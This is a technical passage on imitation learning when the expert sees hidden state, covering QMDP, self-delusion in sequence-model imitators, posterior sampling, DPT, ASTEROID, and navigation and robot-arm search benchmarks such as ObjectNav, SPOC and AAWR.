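QMDP needs a belief, and for a robot in an unknown building the belief covers every map the building might have. Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, avoid computing it. They train a learner to predict the values of a *clairvoyant oracle*, a planner that sees the whole map during training. Their method is a form of interactive imitation:

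1. Draw a map from the training set. Let the learner or the planner act on it up to a randomly chosen step.
2. Take a random action there.
3. Let the planner compute, from the full map, the best return still available after that action.
4. Add the history, the action and this return to the data, retrain the learner, and repeat.

Because the actions in step 2 are random, the learner gets values for actions that the planner would never choose. The data would include using a light switch, for example, which the expert never does in its demonstrations.

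A result similar to the averaging theorem holds when the learner imitates the expert's values. Many maps fit the same history, and each gives a different value for the same action. A learner trained with squared error does best by predicting the mean of these values, as in the steering-angle example. That mean is Σ_s p(s|h) Q(s,a), where h is the history, and choosing the action with the highest mean is QMDP. Choudhury and colleagues prove the equivalence using an imaginary "hallucinating oracle", which keeps a posterior over maps and averages the clairvoyant's values over it. Their performance guarantees compare the learner with this oracle, so if QMDP does badly on a task, a learner that meets the guarantees may do just as badly.

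The method also needs a planner that can put a number on any action, which recordings of human fruit pickers can't supply.

### Exploration and search

In the exploration experiments, a simulated robot chooses a series of viewpoints from which to map an unknown scene. Its reward is the share of occupied cells that its sensor has covered. Choudhury and colleagues trained the learner on 100 maps of each type and compared it with five standard rules for choosing informative views. When the robot could move freely between viewpoints, the learner covered 42–45% of the cells in scenes with two parallel lines, and the best rule covered 36–41%. In simulated offices, the learner covered 69–80% and the best rule 61–72% (all ranges are 95% confidence intervals). In a forest of randomly placed discs, where what the robot has seen is little help in choosing where to look next, a rule that favors uncertain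 areas did as well as the learner.

When the robot could move freely, the researchers trained the learner to predict the immediate gain from the next view, which gave them a stronger guarantee. If a view's expected gain can only shrink as the robot sees more, always taking the view with the highest expected gain earns at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible return, apart from learning errors. When travel was limited, this guarantee no longer applied, and the learner had to predict returns over the whole remaining route. Its advantage was much smaller. On the parallel lines it covered 18–27%, compared with 21–26% for the best rule.

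The second set of experiments concerned route planning. A search algorithm looks for a path by "expanding" positions one at a time, which means checking the moves from each position for collisions. These checks are slow, so the aim is to reach the goal with as few expansions as possible. The clairvoyant planner knows every obstacle, so it can compute how many more expansions are needed from any position.

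The learner needed the fewest expansions in seven of eight types of map. On maps of walls with alternating gaps, its score corresponds to about 390 expansions. A network trained on the same planner's values, but only from the planner's own runs, needed about 2,270, and a search that always headed straight for the goal reached the scale's maximum of 5,000. In a simulated canyon, the method found a path for a helicopter with 18 expansions in a tenth of a second. A*, a standard search algorithm, took 2,531 expansions and seven seconds.

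The learned searches also adapted to what was hidden. When a wall had a gap that could be anywhere along it, the search went to the middle of the map first and then followed the wall. When the gap was at the bottom in 70% of maps, the search tried the bottom first.

These successes are consistent with the earlier failures. Choudhury and colleagues say the method suits both tasks because the actions that reduce uncertainty also bring reward. In exploration, the robot is rewarded for seeing things, so even a planner that already knows the map has to go and look. In route planning, every expansion reveals whether the way is clear, and no single expansion is much more informative than the others. A search also can't dither as the agent in Tiger Door does, because each position leaves the list of candidates once it is expanded.

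They illustrate the opposite case with a robot trapped in a dark room. It loses reward for every moment it stays, and it can't see the door unless it turns on the light. They argue that because the clairvoyant planner always heads for the door, the learner picks up a blind search pattern and takes a long time to get out.

If the learner had the exact averages and could reach the switch from anywhere, it might do a little better than that. Pressing the switch uses up one step wherever the door is. A move is better only if it brings the robot closer to the door on average, and at some point in the room no move does. There the robot would press the switch, unless it could also spend the step doing nothing. As with the tiger, it would turn on the light because no move was better, not because the light would reveal where the door was.

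### Tasks that averaged values cannot solve

In *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) try to identify unsuitable tasks in advance, without solving the full POMDP. They define an *informative action* as one that produces an observation, changes nothing else, and is not the best action in any state for an agent that sees everything. They argue that if the information is worth more than the penalty for getting it, methods built on fully informed values lose at least the difference.

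Their first example is a tiger problem with a reward of 100 for the safe door, 0 for the tiger's door and −1 for listening. They conclude that QMDP and hindsight optimisation never listen. But by their own formula, listening has an average value of −1 + 100 = 99 and opening a door has 50, so the agent listens. Their argument holds for an imitator that copies actions, since the expert never listens, but not for one that averages values. An action that is best in no single state, like the locked door in Poisoned Doors, can still have the highest average.

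Their second example does work. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a car is in one of the other eight cells. Entering the car's cell earns 100, and every other move earns −1. The drone can also climb to see where the car is and come back down, which earns −2 in total. The task ends when the drone returns to the middle or uses up its small budget for moves. A drone that knows where the car is earns 98 on average, so one that climbs first averages 96.

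QMDP gives climbing its correct value of 96, but it gives a sideways move 96.5 because it assumes the drone will see the car after moving one cell, so that a wrong first move would lose only a few steps. The drone therefore moves sideways without looking. It still can't see the car after the move, and it usually runs out of budget before finding it. By Arora and colleagues' calculation, it averages 34.1, about 62 points less than if it had climbed. If the penalty for climbing were 1 instead of 2, QMDP would value climbing at 97 and the drone would climb.

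So an informative action is a warning sign, but its presence doesn't determine what a QMDP agent will do. The agent looks if looking would delay a fully informed agent less than any other available action would. In the tiger problem, the alternative is to open a door and perhaps die, so almost any delay is preferable. The agent fails to look in cases like the drone's, where the alternatives are mild and a well-informed drone could easily correct them.

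One response is to change the rewards used to compute the values. Melo and Ribeiro (2015) add a term for uncertainty to the reward of the fully observable problem, so that actions that gather information gain value. Such a term can distinguish listening from pausing, which the ordinary values can't, but someone has to decide how much reducing uncertainty should be worth.

### Two parts of the avoidable loss

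The table compares the copy, the QMDP agent and the best policy without access to the hidden state. The Frozen Lake and Tiger Door entries for QMDP come from the reconstructed layouts, with no time limit.

| | Averaged actions | Averaged values (QMDP) | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges against costly mistakes | No | Yes, if it can't put off the choice | Yes |
| Probes on purpose | No | No, but may look by coincidence | Yes |
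| Poisoned Doors, four doors | −0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Tiger and treasure, perfect hearing | −45 | 9 | 9 |
| The same with a useless pause | −45 | Pauses for ever | 9 |
| Frozen Lake | −26.6 | Never crosses | 4 |
| Tiger Door | −54 | Stays near the fork | 2 |

Copying therefore loses reward in two ways. In the tiger problem, if the agent can again walk away for a payoff of 0, the copy still earns −45, the best policy that never listens earns 0 by walking away, and the best policy overall earns 9. Of the 54 points lost by copying, 45 come from ignoring how bad a mistake would be and 9 from not finding out where the tiger is.

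Averaging the expert's values can recover the 45 points. If the agent could only open a door or walk away, QMDP would have it walk away. Averaging can't be relied on for the other 9 points, because the expert's return from a given state is the same before and after the agent listens. The agent does earn those 9 points when it can also listen. But if it can pause as well, it earns neither the 45 points nor the 9, because it prefers waiting for an answer that never comes to walking away.

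## What changes when the imitator remembers its own attempts

In most of the tasks so far, the imitator gets only one guess. Opening the tiger's door ends the task, and in Poisoned Doors the good door moves before the next episode, so remembering a failure wouldn't help. Many real searches allow more than one attempt. A household robot that looks for a cup in the wrong cupboard can try the next one, and the cup stays where it was. In tasks like this, an imitator that remembers its failed attempts can learn to search, even though the expert it imitates never does.

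### Searching by guessing

Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors and stays there across attempts. The expert knows where it is and goes straight to it. On the first attempt, the averaged policy picks each door a third of the time. If the imitator opens door A and finds nothing, its posterior for doors A, B and C becomes 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The expert would go to whichever of B and C has the prize, so the averaged policy now picks each half the time. If that attempt also fails, the imitator opens the last door.

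With three doors, an imitator that remembers its failed attempts needs two attempts on average and never more than three. One that forgets them needs three on average and may need many more. With 20 doors, the average is 10.5 attempts with memory and 20 without.

The expert never demonstrated this process of elimination. It arises because the posterior in the averaging theorem changes with every failure. *Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is a search method that draws one hypothesis about the hidden state from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Given a history h, it draws state s with probability p(s|h) and then takes action a with probability π_E(a|s), so its overall probability of taking each action is the same as the averaged policy's. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) derived this mixture of experts as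 the agent that stays closest to the right expert for an unknown environment. They show that, under mild assumptions, its behaviour converges to that expert's.

Posterior sampling isn't always the quickest way to search. If the prize is behind door A 80% of the time and behind each of the other two doors 10% of the time, always trying the likeliest door first takes 1.3 attempts on average. Posterior sampling takes 1.46, because it sometimes starts with an unlikely door. This loss is small compared with those in earlier sections, and posterior sampling seems to refute the claim that imitators never gather information.

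### Why recordings of the expert are not enough

The imitator can search like this only if it has the right probabilities after a failure, and it can't learn them from recordings of the expert. The expert never opens a wrong door, so a network trained on these recordings never encounters an empty room followed by a second attempt during training.

An expert that made occasional mistakes would fill this gap but leave another problem. Each action in a recording is evidence about the hidden state, because the expert knew that state when it acted. A network that has learned to infer the hidden state from recorded actions may do the same with its own actions, which are not evidence because it chose them without knowing the state.

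Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which, so a model of its behaviour correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert opens a box. Suppose the model now picks a box at random but treats the choice as the expert's. It then infers that the prize is in that box and predicts success with certainty, when the true chance is one half. They call this a self-delusion.

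Write o_t for the result of action a_t. An imitator that treats its own actions as the expert's uses the posterior

p(s|h) ∝ p(s) Π_t π_E(a_t|s) p(o_t|s,a_t)

and the correct one is

p(s|h) ∝ p(s) Π_t p(o_t|s,a_t)

The correct version treats the imitator's actions as *interventions*, the causal inference term for changes made from outside the system, so only the results of those actions count as evidence.

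The extra factor can outweigh the results. Ortega and colleagues simulate a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an agent treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this lever is the best, compared with any other lever, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3, but with the extra factor it doubles them. In one of three sample runs, the agent pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20, although it paid out only five times. In a second run, the agent also settled on a wrong lever. In three further runs, the agent treated its pulls as interventions and found the best lever each time.

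*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows when this happens. Its agent also has five options, and after each choice it receives feedback, sometimes false, on whether the choice was right. A small change in the error rate of either the expert or the feedback could switch the agent from matching the expert to failing completely. In one failing case, the agent kept repeating its first choice and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 choices.

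A calculation like the one for the levers explains the abrupt switch. If the expert is right 90% of the time, each time the agent chooses an option, it multiplies its odds on that option by 36. When 1% of the feedback is false, hearing "wrong" divides the odds by 99, which more than cancels the increase, so the agent soon gives up on a bad option. When 5% is false, hearing "wrong" divides them by only 19, so the agent grows more confident in the option each time it tries it and is told it is wrong. A less reliable expert does less harm, because its choices are weaker evidence. With the correct posterior, the agent matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

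These agents applied the two formulas exactly, but trained networks behave similarly. Swamy and colleagues gave simulated running robots a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the imitator could observe only whether it was above or below the target. Adding the last five steps of history made the cloned policy worse on average, while a policy trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline. Builders of self-driving systems had already reported cloned policies that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) warns of the same delusions when a language model simulates an agent after training on text by agents who had information the model lacks.

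More recordings wouldn't solve the problem, even if they contained every possible sequence of events. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but during training the imitator opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The engineers could switch to a recording that starts with box 2, but it comes from a day when the prize was in box 2, so the imitator would find the prize and never the frog.

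Ortega and colleagues conclude that the imitator has to act for itself while an expert who knows the hidden state labels the actions it should have taken. Their reason for this interactive imitation is that recordings of an expert who acts on a hidden state bias the imitator, however large its network and however much data it has. DAgger was designed for a different purpose, correcting the imitator's errors, and that benefit shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert.

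### Learning from random attempts

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep the expert's action labels but replace the expert's histories with those of another agent. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) contains a record of that agent acting (often at random) in a task, a situation from the same task, and the action an expert would take there. The network, a transformer like those behind language models, learns to predict the expert's action from the record and the situation. When deployed, it starts with an empty record and adds its own attempts. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns only through the record.

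The random agent didn't know the hidden state, so its choices provide no evidence about it, and the network learns to rely only on the results of those choices. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained network as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, drawing one task from it, and following the best policy for that task.

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling under three main conditions. The network must fit its training data exactly, the training data must cover the histories that can arise, and the actions in the record must depend only on what the acting agent had observed. Records that include expert demonstrations violate the third condition, called *compliance*. Two compliant sources with the same coverage produce the same network even if they behave very differently, because the probabilities of their actions cancel out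 of Bayes' rule.

The equivalence implies a bound on DPT's *regret*, the total reward it loses over all its attempts compared with an expert that knew the task from the start. In tasks with finitely many states and actions, DPT's expected regret over K attempts grows at most roughly in proportion to √K, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

In one experiment, DPT searched a dark room of 10 × 10 squares for an invisible goal, with a reward of 1 for each step spent on the goal. Lee and colleagues tested DPT on 20 goal positions not used in training. Given records of random wandering, which had earned an average reward of 1.1 per episode, it earned 61.5. With no records, it found the goals by exploring, and did so faster than a network trained to imitate another algorithm's learning process. On five-lever problems, its regret over 500 pulls matched that of standard exploration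 algorithms.

Coverage is the weak point, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and random behaviour produces few useful ones. In the lighthouse task with N = 10 and sight of one cell, an agent that moves at random for ten steps sees an end of the line in only 1 run out of 256. The other 255 records contain no information about the goal. The problem is worse for a robot with many joints. When Poddar and colleagues trained DPT to steer a simulated four-legged robot to a hidden goal, its success rate was about zero.

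### Learning from the student's own attempts

Poddar and colleagues replace the random records with the student's own. Their method, ASTEROID, doesn't need to cover every history, only those the student will actually produce. It builds them up in rounds. In the three-door search, the rounds go as follows:

1. In round 0, the student trains on the expert's trajectories with no record of earlier attempts. It learns to pick a door at random every time.
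2. In round 1, the student makes one attempt, say at door A. The expert then does the task with the prize in the same place. The student trains to predict the expert's actions, with its own attempt as context. If A was empty, the expert goes to B in half of such examples and to C in the other half. If A had the prize, the expert always goes to A.
3. In round 2, the updated student makes two attempts before the expert's turn. If it has found A and B empty, the expert always goes to C, and the student learns to do the same.

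We can calculate how often the student opens the right door after each round. The round 1 student remembers only its latest attempt, so on its third try it may go back to the first door.

| Training so far | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Round 1 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Round 2 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The expert walks to the prize in every round. The failed attempts come from the student, which made them without knowing where the prize was, so they automatically satisfy Lee and colleagues' compliance condition.

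Some tasks allow only one episode, and the hidden state may change during it. In these tasks, the student acts for part of the episode, and the expert takes over from that point and finishes the task. The student learns to continue as the expert did. In later rounds, the student acts for longer before the expert takes over.

### Sticking to one guess

In both ASTEROID and DAgger, the student acts and an expert shows what to do. But in DAgger the expert labels every step the student takes, while in ASTEROID the student imitates a whole stretch of the expert's own behaviour. Poddar and colleagues report that training on per-step labels worked less well than plain cloning, even when the student had a memory.

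The lighthouse task shows how this can happen. Suppose the goal is ten cells away on one side, and each attempt starts from the middle and lasts ten steps. A policy cloned from the expert's walks chooses its first direction at random. If it remembers that step, it keeps going the same way, because the expert never turned round, and it reaches the goal in half of its attempts. With DAgger, the student learns the random walk described earlier, choosing a direction at random at every step. To see the goal in time, it has to choose the right direction nine times in a row, which happens in 1 attempt out of 512.

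Both policies sample hypotheses from a posterior, but the DAgger student draws a new one at every step, while the clone keeps its first for the whole attempt. The clone does this because it treats its own first step as the expert's, which is the self-delusion described above. Within a single attempt, this mistake is useful because the policy keeps one hypothesis long enough to test it. The mistake does harm when it carries over to the next attempt and the policy does not use the result of the last one.

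ASTEROID treats finished attempts differently from the current one. The student produces the finished attempts, so only their results matter. During training, the expert produces the current attempt, so the student continues it as the expert would. In the lighthouse task, that means sticking to one guess until an end of the line comes into view, which is also what the best policy does.

The benefit of committing to a guess also explains why Swamy and colleagues got better results with DAgger than with cloning. Their agents got feedback after every choice, so an agent lost nothing by drawing a new hypothesis each time. Poddar and colleagues' robots, by contrast, have to make many movements towards one place before learning whether it was the right one.

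### How well ASTEROID searches

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, including grid searches, mazes, a simulated home and robot arms with limited senses, using three random seeds for most of them. With the same number of attempts at test time, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of the comparison methods. In one of the hardest tasks, a simulated arm had to find and lift a cube using only touch sensors and a memory of its past movements. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time. Cloning succeeded about 48% of the time, partly because some starting positions required little searching.

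The paper also reports that ASTEROID needed up to about 100 times fewer interactions with the environment than baselines that learn from reward. This figure comes from the robot arm tasks, where the baselines used about 100 million steps. On a task where an arm has to find a peg and insert it into a hole, ASTEROID's four rounds used about 16,000 episodes of at most 240 steps, or about 4 million steps. That is 25 times fewer than the baselines used. The 100-fold figure probably reflects how early ASTEROID overtakes them, since one round takes about a million steps. Neither figure includes training the expert, which took about eight hours of reinforcement learning with full sight of the peg and the hole.

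On the same task, with only a camera on the robot's wrist, ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic that controlled the arm by writing short programs, succeeded about 50% of the time. When Claude could see everything, it succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with 90% for ASTEROID's expert. Limited sight lowered Claude's success rate by about 15 points, and the ASTEROID student was about 12 points below its expert. Most of the gap between the two systems seems to come from skill at handling the peg, although Poddar and colleagues take Claude's lower score as a sign that such models lack the ability to explore.

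The researchers also moved a policy from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cube from somewhere in a 10 by 2 centimetre strip with its cameras off. Its only sign of a miss was the gripper closing completely. According to the project page, *Real-world Robot Manipulation*, ASTEROID picked up the cube in 60% of trials and behaviour cloning in 20%. Each method had ten trials, and if the two were equally good, a lead this large for ASTEROID would still occur about one time in 12, so the robot test is encouraging but weak evidence by itself.

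The search also depends on where the goals were during training. In a navigation task, Poddar and colleagues trained the student on goals at a distance of 0.7 from the start. Its return was 0.99 of the maximum for new goals at that distance, but only 0.41 for goals at a distance of 1.0.

### An action that is never worth trying

The robot learns something when it grasps at an empty spot on the table, but it does so because the cube might be there. Posterior sampling chooses every action this way, by doing what the expert would do under some hypothesis, so the zero-probability argument still applies to actions the expert wouldn't take under any hypothesis. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about agents that guess a task and then act on the guess: they cannot represent exploration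 that differs from doing the task.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which this limit greatly reduces the agent's reward. The agent chooses repeatedly among actions 0 to K. One of actions 1 to K, each equally likely, is the right one and always gives a reward of 1. The other K − 1 give 0. Action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the right action, so using it once identifies the right action, however large K is. For example, a reward of 0.05 means that the right action is number 10.

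Action 0 never gives a reward above 0.5, so an expert that knows θ never takes it, and neither does a posterior-sampling agent. The posterior-sampling agent tries actions 1 to K one at a time and fails (K − 1)/2 times on average, losing 1 point each time compared with the expert. An agent that starts with action 0 loses 1 − 1/(2θ) on that step and nothing afterwards. The table gives the average total loss for each approach.

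| Number of options (K) | Posterior sampling | Action 0 first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 49.50 | 0.97 |

With two options, guessing is better than action 0, because a wrong guess is just as informative and half of guesses are right. With three or more options, action 0 is better, and its advantage grows without limit as the number of options increases. Remembering past attempts doesn't help a posterior-sampling agent discover this advantage.

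Russo and Van Roy's method, *information-directed sampling*, does choose action 0 when there are many options. At each step it minimises the squared expected regret divided by the expected information gain about which action is best. With K = 100, this ratio is about 0.2 for action 0 and 17.5 for a guess. With K = 2, it is 0.56 for action 0 and 0.36 for a guess, so the method guesses. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), information-directed sampling often outperforms Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically.

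They admit that the example is somewhat contrived and add one closer to practice. In everyday terms, one of 64 ingredients works, and a blend's reward is proportional to how much of that ingredient it contains. A single ingredient gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/64. An equal blend of 32 ingredients gives 1/32 with probability 1/2, so its expected reward is also 1/64. But testing the blend rules out half of the ingredients, and six such tests are enough to find the one that works. Posterior sampling tests one ingredient at a time and may fail 63 times. Testing a blend at the first step would not lower its expected reward at that step, but it never tests one, because no blend is the best choice once the working ingredient is known.

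Poddar and colleagues accept this limit for ASTEROID. They write that "the student cannot reduce its uncertainty" when the hidden information "can only be gathered outside this support", meaning by doing things the expert does not do.

Where trying does work, the agent still has to be able to recover from its first failures. Suppose the goal in Tiger Door stayed in the same place for ten attempts. A copy that forgot each attempt would average −54 every time, or −540 in total. A copy that remembered would average −54 on the first attempt and earn 6 on each of the other nine, for a total of 0. An agent that pressed the button on the first attempt would earn 2 and then 6 each time, for a total of 56. Memory therefore recovers most of the loss, but only if the agent survives its first mistake, and a robot that falls through the ice on a frozen lake cannot try again.

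So the claim that imitators never gather information is too strong. An imitator that remembers its own attempts, and trains on histories like the ones it will produce, can learn to search by trying things that might work. But it can't learn, from the expert's choices, to take an action that is useful only for the information it reveals. In the dark lava maze, it could try a different path after each failure until it found one that led across, but it would never turn on the light.

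## Evidence from navigation, robots and language models

Researchers designed the lava mazes, the frozen lake and the door tasks to expose the imitation gap. Searching a home for an object is a fairer test of whether the gap matters in practice, because household robots will need to do it. Engineers have trained robots for this task on demonstrations from planners given the object's location and from people who have to look for it.

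### Planners that know and people who search

In ObjectNav, a standard test, a simulated robot has to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, in a home it has never seen. Its camera records colour and depth, and it knows its position relative to where it started, but it has no map. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object in at most 500 steps. For *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) hired people online to steer the robot from a web browser. These people saw only the colour images, so they had less information than the policy trained to imitate them.

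The human searches took 243 steps on average and brought 68% of the floor into view. A planner that followed the shortest path to the nearest suitable object took 67 steps and brought 33% into view. Because the planner's runs were shorter, Ramrakhya and colleagues used 114,000 of them against 35,000 human searches, so that each set contained about 8 million steps. They then trained a network with memory to imitate each set. In new homes, the network trained on the planner's runs found the object in 4.4% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for the one trained on human searches.

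The researchers also classified what each agent did in a sample of 300 runs:

| Agent | Floor area seen | Peeks into rooms | Turns on the spot to look around | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the planner | 31% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Copy of the people | 72% | 20% | 4% | 55% |
| Trained on reward | 67% | 10% | 0% | 49% |
| People | 70% | 14% | 5% | 52% |

The policy trained to imitate the planner saw about a third of each home, almost exactly as much as the planner did. That is enough for a planner heading towards the object, but the imitating policy usually wasn't heading towards it.

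In a second task, the robot had to find an object, pick it up and put it on a named piece of furniture. With objects in new positions, the policy trained to imitate people succeeded in 17.5% of runs, and the policy trained to imitate the planner succeeded in 1.7%. People often retraced their steps by walking backwards, an action the planner never used.

Missing searches may not explain the whole difference. A person who wanders through a home also shows the robot how to get out of tight corners, which a planner never gets into. The policy cloned from the planner may therefore have done worse partly because mistakes build up, as they ordinarily do in cloning. Ramrakhya and colleagues used only recorded demonstrations, so their results can't separate the two causes. The behaviour counts are better evidence than the success rates, because they show that the policy cloned from the planner rarely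 did the things that make up a search.

*PIRLNav* (2023) scaled up this approach by cloning 77,000 human demonstrations and then continuing with reinforcement learning. It reached 65% success on ObjectNav, the best result at the time. The paper also tested demonstrations from a frontier-exploration planner, which isn't given the object's location and keeps heading for the edge of the area it has seen. Human demonstrations gave better results than this planner or shortest paths, both before and after reinforcement learning. This held even when comparing cloned policies that did equally well in the training homes.

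The frontier planner also searches, so people must offer something more than a search. They probably search in a better order. Someone looking for a bed can skip the kitchen after a glance, while a frontier planner may cover all of it.

Weihs and colleagues compared training methods instead of demonstrators. On a different ObjectNav benchmark, their imitator succeeded in 13.6% of runs, an agent trained on reward in 31.6%, and an agent trained on a mixture of the two in 29.9%, so adding the expert's labels to the reward didn't help. The imitation gap would produce this pattern, but so would an imitator that often failed to recognise the object or got stuck on furniture. Success rates are also a poor measure of how an agent searches. In the Habitat-Web comparison, the agent trained on reward found objects about as often as the agent trained to imitate people, but made half as many peeks into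 rooms.

Weihs and colleagues also used PointNav, in which the agent receives the coordinates of its goal. The agent still doesn't know the layout of the walls, so it may have to explore a little, but it doesn't have to search for the goal. A poor result for imitation on PointNav would therefore be even weaker evidence about information gathering than a poor result on ObjectNav.

### A shortest-path copy that searches

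The strongest counterevidence is *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which Luca Weihs co-wrote. It trained a simulated robot to find objects by imitating only shortest paths. In new houses, the robot looked into rooms, left them and backtracked, although no demonstration showed a search. It found the object in 57% of runs, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning for twice as long on the same hardware found it in 36.5%. On a real robot, a version of SPOC trained on several tasks found the object in half of its trials, and in 83% with a separate object detector.

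Ehsani and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see which parts mattered. The first three rows of the table start from a robot trained only to find objects, and the last three from one trained on four tasks at once.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training houses instead of 10,000 | 57.0% | 43.5% |
| 10,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000 | 57.0% | 39.0% |
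| An expert that explores until the object is visible | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| Training sequences of 10 steps instead of 100 | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| An older image-recognition network | 55.0% | 19.6% |
| Perfect detection of the target object | 55.0% | 85.0% |

They conclude that the robot fails mainly because it doesn't recognise objects, and that shortest-path demonstrations limit its exploration much less than expected. The jump to 85% supports this, because a robot that couldn't search would seldom have had the object in view, and perfect detection would have helped it little.

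Part of the explanation is that the agent in this task looks for the object by going to rooms, so it never needs a separate action to gather information, such as turning on a light. The object might be in any room, so the expert sometimes goes to each kind of room. The imitator can therefore search by guessing where the object is and going there, as in posterior sampling.

But this doesn't explain how the robot learned to leave a room without the object. A shortest-path expert never enters a room by mistake, so its demonstrations contain no failed attempts to learn from. The likely answer is that many demonstrations start in a room without the object, so the expert's first move is to leave. A room the robot has entered by mistake looks much like one of these starting rooms.

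The training method may have strengthened the resemblance. To help the robot cope with long runs, Ehsani and colleagues cut the demonstrations into sequences of up to 100 steps and randomly shifted the time shown to the network by up to 900 steps. As a side effect, the network often trained on sequences in which an expert left an empty room at what appeared to be step 500, with no record of how the expert had got there.

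A robot that has only learned to leave empty rooms will search, though inefficiently. Suppose five rooms open off one hall, the robot starts in an empty one, and the object is in one of the other four. The robot needs 2.5 more visits on average to find the object if it remembers every room it has visited, and 4 if it knows only that the current room is empty. Given enough time, it would still find most objects without much memory.

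The table is weak evidence that memory matters more than this. Shorter training sequences cut success from 55% to 34%, but they also cut success at picking up an object already in view, which needs no search, from 90% to 57%. Much of what the robot gained from longer sequences must therefore have been skill at moving and handling things.

Ehsani and colleagues attribute the earlier failures of shortest-path imitation partly to a lack of variety in the training houses. Variety helps, but it can't be the main reason SPOC did so much better than the policy trained to imitate the planner in Habitat-Web. With only 100 training houses, SPOC still succeeded ten times as often as that policy, which had 56. SPOC's better image-recognition network probably accounts for more of the difference.

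Finding objects in the SPOC houses may also take less searching. In SPOC's successful runs with perfect detection, the shortest possible run averaged about 72% of the length of the robot's own. For people in Habitat-Web, the shortest route averaged only about 45% of the distance they walked. The two benchmarks measure length differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SPOC's robot often came across the object without a long detour.

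The result for the exploring expert is harder to reconcile with the theory. This expert has to search, so its copy should have learned to search better, as it did in Grislain and colleagues' maze. Instead, success fell by 10.5 points, about twice the standard error for a test of some 200 runs. This may have happened because the exploring expert still has privileged information. It receives a signal from the simulator as soon as the object becomes visible, whereas the imitator has to recognise the object from the image. When the expert turns towards a mug that is only a few pixels wide, the imitator can't detect the reason. The expert may also have searched badly, and a copy can't be expected to search better than its expert.

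SPOC therefore shows that copying a privileged expert can produce a useful search when every place worth checking is also a place the expert might go. The evidence that SPOC searches like a person is weaker, because Ehsani and colleagues illustrate its peeking and backtracking with individual runs. They report that it visits about half the rooms, but they don't count the behaviours as Ramrakhya and colleagues did.

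### Robots that have to aim their own cameras

A robot arm with a wrist camera sees only what the wrist points at, so it may have to move just to look. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct robot evidence, apart from ASTEROID's short trial with a real arm.

In one of their simulated tasks, the arm has to find an object on a table and pick it up. The researchers trained an expert that knew the object's position, then trained a second policy to copy it using only the wrist camera. The copy improved quickly but levelled off at 80% success. It had learned to move towards the middle of the table, where the camera could usually see the object. When the object was in a corner, the camera missed it and the copy failed. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert went straight for the object because it took no account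 of what the camera could see.

The averaging theorem predicts much the same behaviour. If the object may be anywhere on the table, the expert's movements towards it average out to a movement towards the middle. In the steering example, the policy drove a car into a pillar by following this sort of average, but here the average movement happens to give the camera a good view. The copy therefore accidentally gets most of the benefit of looking, but it fails when it needs to look deliberately.

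Hu and colleagues' own method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), reached 100% on this task by learning to scan the table. Like cloning, it trains the policy to repeat recorded actions, but it weights each action by exp(A/β). A estimates how much better the action was than the robot's usual behaviour, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. The network that estimates A receives the object's true position during training, while the policy receives only the camera image. A movement that brings the object into view gets a large weight if it leads to more reward, even though an expert that knew the position would never have made it.

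The team then tested the method on real robots. In four tasks, an arm had to find a toy among shelves and cabinets using its wrist camera. Once the toy was in view, a general-purpose robot policy called π0 took over and tried to grasp it. The first number in each cell below is a search score out of 100, based on whether the toy came into view and whether the robot approached it and kept it in view. The second is the percentage of runs that ended in a grasp.

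| Task | AAWR | Same method without extra sensors in training | Cloning | Programmed sweep of all hiding places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first toy | 92 / 44 | 80 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 64 / 44 |
| Bookshelf, second toy | 81 / 44 | 63 / 17 | 48 / 17 | 96 / 22 |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78 / 40 | 52 / 10 | 28 / 15 | 53 / 45 |
| Two shelves and cabinet | 73 / 50 | 33 / 40 | 32 / 15 | 78 / 30 |

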